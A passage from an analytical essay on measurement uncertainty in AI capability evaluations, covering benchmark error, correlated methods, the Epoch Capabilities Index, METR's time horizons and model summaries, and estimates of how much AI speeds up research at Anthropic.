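|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.2 points | 84% | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.2 points | under 1% | 3.1 points |

With 5,000 questions the report looks five times as precise as with 200, but the result is only a little closer to the truth.

Even the interval's estimate of sampling error is right only if the questions are a random draw from a larger pool, which is rare in benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that only 7% of the benchmarks they reviewed chose their questions purely at random, and about another 10% did so partly. Many used whatever data were easy to get, so an interval computed from their questions describes a pool that nobody has defined.

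Evaluators can deal with this by listing the errors that the interval leaves out and giving the size and direction of each. Barry does this for time horizons in a note for METR. Besides the usual factor of two for the choice of tasks, he reports that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. A reader worried about overestimating a system can then reduce its 50% horizon by 35%, a correction they couldn't get from a bootstrap interval.

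The list also helps in deciding what to pay for next. In the example above, increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to 5,000 would lower the typical error from 3.3 points to 3.1. Having engineers check the original 1,000 and remove half of the scoring bias would lower the error to about 2.1 points.

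## How much does combining several methods help?

Adding questions to a test doesn't fix faults in its scoring, but a second method with different faults can expose them. If both methods have the same faults, their results can agree and still be wrong.

Suppose two methods each estimate how much AI speeds up a research team, and each has a standard error of 30%. If their errors are independent, averaging the two estimates cuts the error to 30 ÷ √2, or 21%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average still has an error of 28%. For k equally good methods, the formula is

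error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

where σ is the error of one method and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two.

| Number of methods | Independent errors | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 21% | 24% | 28% |
| 4 | 15% | 21% | 28% |
| 10 | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Shared errors also make methods agree with each other. The difference between two estimates of this kind has a standard deviation of 42% if their errors are independent, but only 19% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Close agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless there is some reason to think the methods would err in different ways. For example, if METR calculated time horizons with a dozen different curves, an error in the human times like the 2.3-fold one that ErnestScribbler considered would shift all twelve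 results together.

For example, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics. WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems without external tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because AI companies have not focused their recent training on that set-up. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a real change.

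### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks because each one is useful only for a short time. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark can only separate models that score in the middle of its range, and models improve too fast to stay there long.

An index gets around this by fitting all the scores at once, with a curve much like the one METR uses for time horizons:

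expected score = σ(a(C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Each model has one C for all benchmarks, and each benchmark has one D for all models, so two models can be compared even if no single benchmark suits both.

Suppose a weak model takes only an easy benchmark, a strong model takes only a hard one, and a middling model takes both. Both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

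| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 27% | not tested |
| Middling | 88% | 50% |
| Strong | not tested | 88% |

1. Convert each score p into ln(p/(1 − p)), which equals C − D. A score of 27% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 88% becomes 2.
2. On the easy benchmark, the middling model is 3 units above the weak one.
3. On the hard benchmark, the strong model is 2 units above the middling one.
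4. The strong model is therefore 5 units above the weak one.

With 200 independent questions in each benchmark, the 95% interval for this gap is about 4.3 to 5.7. But the weak and strong models have no benchmark in common, so they can be compared only through the middling model's scores. If the middling model was trained on some questions from the easy benchmark and would otherwise have scored 73% on it, the true gap would be 4, which is outside the interval.

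Combining more benchmarks reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the ECI uses 37 benchmarks. Using that many is a big improvement over a single test if their errors are mostly unrelated. But if the errors have a correlation of even 0.3, perhaps because companies train on similar problems, 37 benchmarks average out error only about as well as three independent ones.

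Epoch has since moved the index to a Bayesian model. Barry writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit can produce thousands of sets of abilities compatible with the benchmark scores, and the share of sets in which model A is above model B is the probability that A is better. Suppose two models score 166 and 164 on the index, each with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors were independent, the first model would have about a 76% chance of being better. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, because the same faulty benchmarks raise or lower both scores, the chance would be about 87%.

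The uncertainty is much more noticeable when someone uses an index to measure the pace of progress. For example, METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic is 1.5 to 2.8.

### What is a point worth?

An index point has no meaning outside its index, unlike a time horizon, which is measured in hours. Whoever builds the index has to choose a score for a reference model (the ECI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130) and the size of one point. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may do no more than rank the models.

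The choice of scale matters most for claims about acceleration. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 100, 110 and 121. The gains are 10 points and then 11, so progress seems to be speeding up. On a logarithmic scale, the two gains are equal. Both scales rank the models in the same order, and choosing between them requires an assumption about how scores rise with ability.

Converting index points into hours adds another error. Before METR published a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, Todd used the relationship between Anthropic's index and earlier horizons to predict about 40 hours at 50% success. METR's later interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes that prediction, but it is wide enough to include ten hours too. Naam's comparison with internal data from OpenAI and Google shows how far such conversions can be from real work. Nguyen and Fithian fit ability and human completion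 time in the same model, which keeps the results in hours but works only for tasks that have human completion times.

Todd also describes an apparent conflict between two indices. An outside estimate put Mythos Preview's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at about 161, which was on trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model seemed to have made six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on scores at the top of Epoch's.

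However, a reader pointed out under the post that the outside estimate was a conversion of Anthropic's scores, so both results relied on the same data. Todd had also heard that the 161 was slightly too high, because Anthropic had assigned the score of 130 to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original.

The comparisons used different trends. Anthropic's models had been behind the field on the ECI, so a model that caught up could be on the field's trend and far above Anthropic's own. METR found a similar difference later in the year. Its estimate of the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

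### Horizons beside judgment tasks

For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues used METR's time horizons, METR's own index (the MCI), and a few tasks that depend on judgment. The update extended the exponential trend in time horizons, but the same models looked less impressive on the judgment tasks.

METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

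METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a doubling time for them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Even the finding of no useful designs doesn't rule out some ability. If METR's staff had scored 30 independent designs and rejected them all, the true share of useful ones could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. That rate might be enough for a researcher who could recognise a good design in a few minutes.

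Averaging the results would have hidden their disagreement, which is the most interesting finding. Suppose an index contains 20 tests that a program can score and two that need judgment. If a new model gains 10 points on each of the 20 and nothing on the other two, its average still rises by 9.1 points. Someone asking whether AI can take over research would learn more from the two tests whose scores didn't change. The disagreement is no reason to doubt either result, because a model can be good at long programming tasks and bad at deciding what is worth measuring.

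### METR's summaries for Anthropic's models

As models became too capable for its tasks to measure, METR changed the mix of evidence it used to assess them. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, so the tasks couldn't set an upper limit on its ability. METR supplemented the tasks with trends from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic. Both suggested that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend.

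Mythos 5 also showed weaknesses. It sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly what to measure and which information to prioritise. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research on leading projects lasting several weeks. A software score and a trend line alone could not have supported that conclusion.

By September, METR was relying mainly on information from Anthropic. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee, which it supplemented with its own tests. Later that month, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days, and cautioned that the work was not meant to check compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

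The summary for Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. METR (2026) judged the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". This conclusion relied mainly on three pieces of evidence:

- a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, METR's restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible
- Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire
- an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

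All three supported the claim of a large improvement. METR limited that claim to verifiable tasks, the kind the speedrun tests. It was uncertain about the broader question, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

These three pieces of evidence are worth less than three independent ones, because Anthropic supplied two of them. If each had an error of 30%, and the errors in the questionnaire and the interview had a correlation of 0.8, the average of all three would have an error of 21%. Averaging just two independent methods, each with an error of 30%, would give the same result.

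METR recorded its observations on 23 September, before it finished its much larger study of research at Anthropic. It refers readers to that study for its broader understanding, because the study drew on far more internal information. In effect, this gives the better-informed assessment priority if the two conflict, which is sensible. But the larger study also covers the same early version of Mythos 5.2, under the name "Model 3 Early", so agreement between the two documents isn't independent confirmation.

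### From lines of code to research speed

Indirect methods can add independent evidence, but they need more assumptions. In a July 2026 note, Kwa tried to estimate from a single published figure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. The figure was that the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa used a standard economic formula (Cobb-Douglas) for output that needs two inputs, here code and everything else:

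uplift = M^β

M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is √8, or 2.83. This assumes that AI helps only with code.

The formula also makes an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. The two are complements if a researcher can't do much with extra code unless someone also thinks of more experiments, and substitutes if extra code can make up for less thinking. Kwa varied this assumption over a wide range and the estimate hardly moved, because two effects nearly cancel out. When code and other work are complements, researchers shift their time away from coding, so only an enormous coding speed-up could have produced eight times the code, and that speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. When they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a much smaller speed-up could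 have produced the same amount of code.

They cancel out only because 8 happens to be close to e², or about 7.4. Over the range where the model gives an uplift of 2.75 to 2.91 for eight times the code, it gives 3.4 to 6.0 for twenty times the code. So an estimate that is robust this year may not be robust next year, even if the method stays the same.

Other assumptions matter more. The note keeps β at one half for simplicity. In the table, the rows for 30% and 70% apply Kwa's formula to other values of β, and the remaining rows are Kwa's.

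| Assumption | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Half of working time went on coding before AI | 2.83 |
| 30% of working time | 1.87 |
| 70% of working time | 4.29 |
| Code and other work are complements or substitutes | 2.75 to 2.91 |
| AI speeds up routine code more than important code | 2.33 to 2.66 |
| The same, and AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function | 1.84 to 2.08 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times as fast | 3.22 |

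The 1.83 figure for wordier code comes from only ten developers in METR's early-2025 trial and has an interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, when code per person had reached 2.5 times its old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times the old level.

Researchers may also be producing code that they would not have bothered to write by hand. At METR, Kwa has seen people build a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such code adds to the total but contributes little to the research.

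Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. The note says at the start that others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did. Two careful people could accept the same eightfold figure and still disagree about whether the estimate should be above or below 2.

The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot with a fixed research task can't resolve the question, because the pilot compares two AI systems, whereas Kwa compares working with AI to working without it. For the same reason, averaging 1.8 and 2.5 would make no sense.

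Anthropic reported in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace. Kwa's result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the overall pace depends on computing power as well as researchers. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speed-up equals the researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 therefore raises the overall pace by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.52.

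The choice of method still matters after this conversion. Todd reports that Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, while Greenblatt estimated the actual gain at about 1.6 times. Under Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold gain makes the overall pace 2.1 times as fast, a gain of 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast, and Kwa's figure of 2.5 makes it 1.7 times as fast. Only the staff's self-reports imply that the overall pace at least doubles, and Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold productivity gain would not double it.

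### Choosing and weighing the evidence

A company with several results can choose the convenient one. Suppose progress is really 2.2 times as fast as before, the threshold is 2, and each method has the error that METR's range for Anthropic implies. A single method then has about a 33% chance of giving a figure below the threshold, and with four independent methods there is about an 80% chance that at least one does.

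Even a company that considers all the available evidence may have no stated method for combining it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's process for its policy thresholds this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he disagrees with the one about automated research for Mythos 5.2.

The biology results for that model show the difficulty. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed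 the decision.

Averaging several methods equally can be less accurate than using the best one alone. If one method has an error of 10% and another has an independent error of 30%, their simple average has an error of 16%. Weighting each method by the inverse of its squared error gives the better one 90% of the weight and reduces the error to 9.5%. But evaluators rarely know the errors well enough to calculate these weights, and a company that chooses the weights after seeing the results can again get the answer it wants.

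Companies can deal with much of this by fixing the weights in advance and publishing them. They could also show whether other reasonable weights would change the decision. If they wouldn't, the exact choice of weights matters little for that decision.

A rule that counts how many methods show a crossing needs no weights. The table assumes three independent methods, each of which gives a false alarm 5% of the time and misses a real crossing 30% of the time.

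| Act when a crossing shows up in | False alarm | Missed crossing |
|---|---|---|
| At least one method | 14% | 3% |
| At least two | 0.7% | 22% |
| All three | 0.01% | 66% |

If a missed crossing is much worse than a false alarm, the company should act on a single positive result. Requiring all three methods to agree misses two thirds of real crossings. If the methods share most of their errors, all three rules perform much like a single method.

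A combined index can also become the new headline number. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic uses its index score as a proxy for whether a model is much more advanced. Anthropic uses this one score to judge both whether the previous model sped up progress and whether the new one will. The review accepts this from a company acting in good faith, but considers it a poor basis for regulation because other companies might be looking for a reason to go ahead. Publishing the separate results next to the index would make it harder to hide a sharp rise in one dangerous skill behind an ordinary overall score.

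Outside review, the usual way to handle confidential evidence, has limits. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for Opus 5.5 and both Mythos models from the autumn, though METR approved the final text. For the larger study, METR secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the study's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

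A reviewer who sees the confidential data can object if the company chooses a convenient interpretation. Errors in the data are harder to catch. METR could spot a misleading summary of the 212 benchmark scores for Mythos 5.1, but it would have to rerun some of the benchmarks to find out whether the scores were right.
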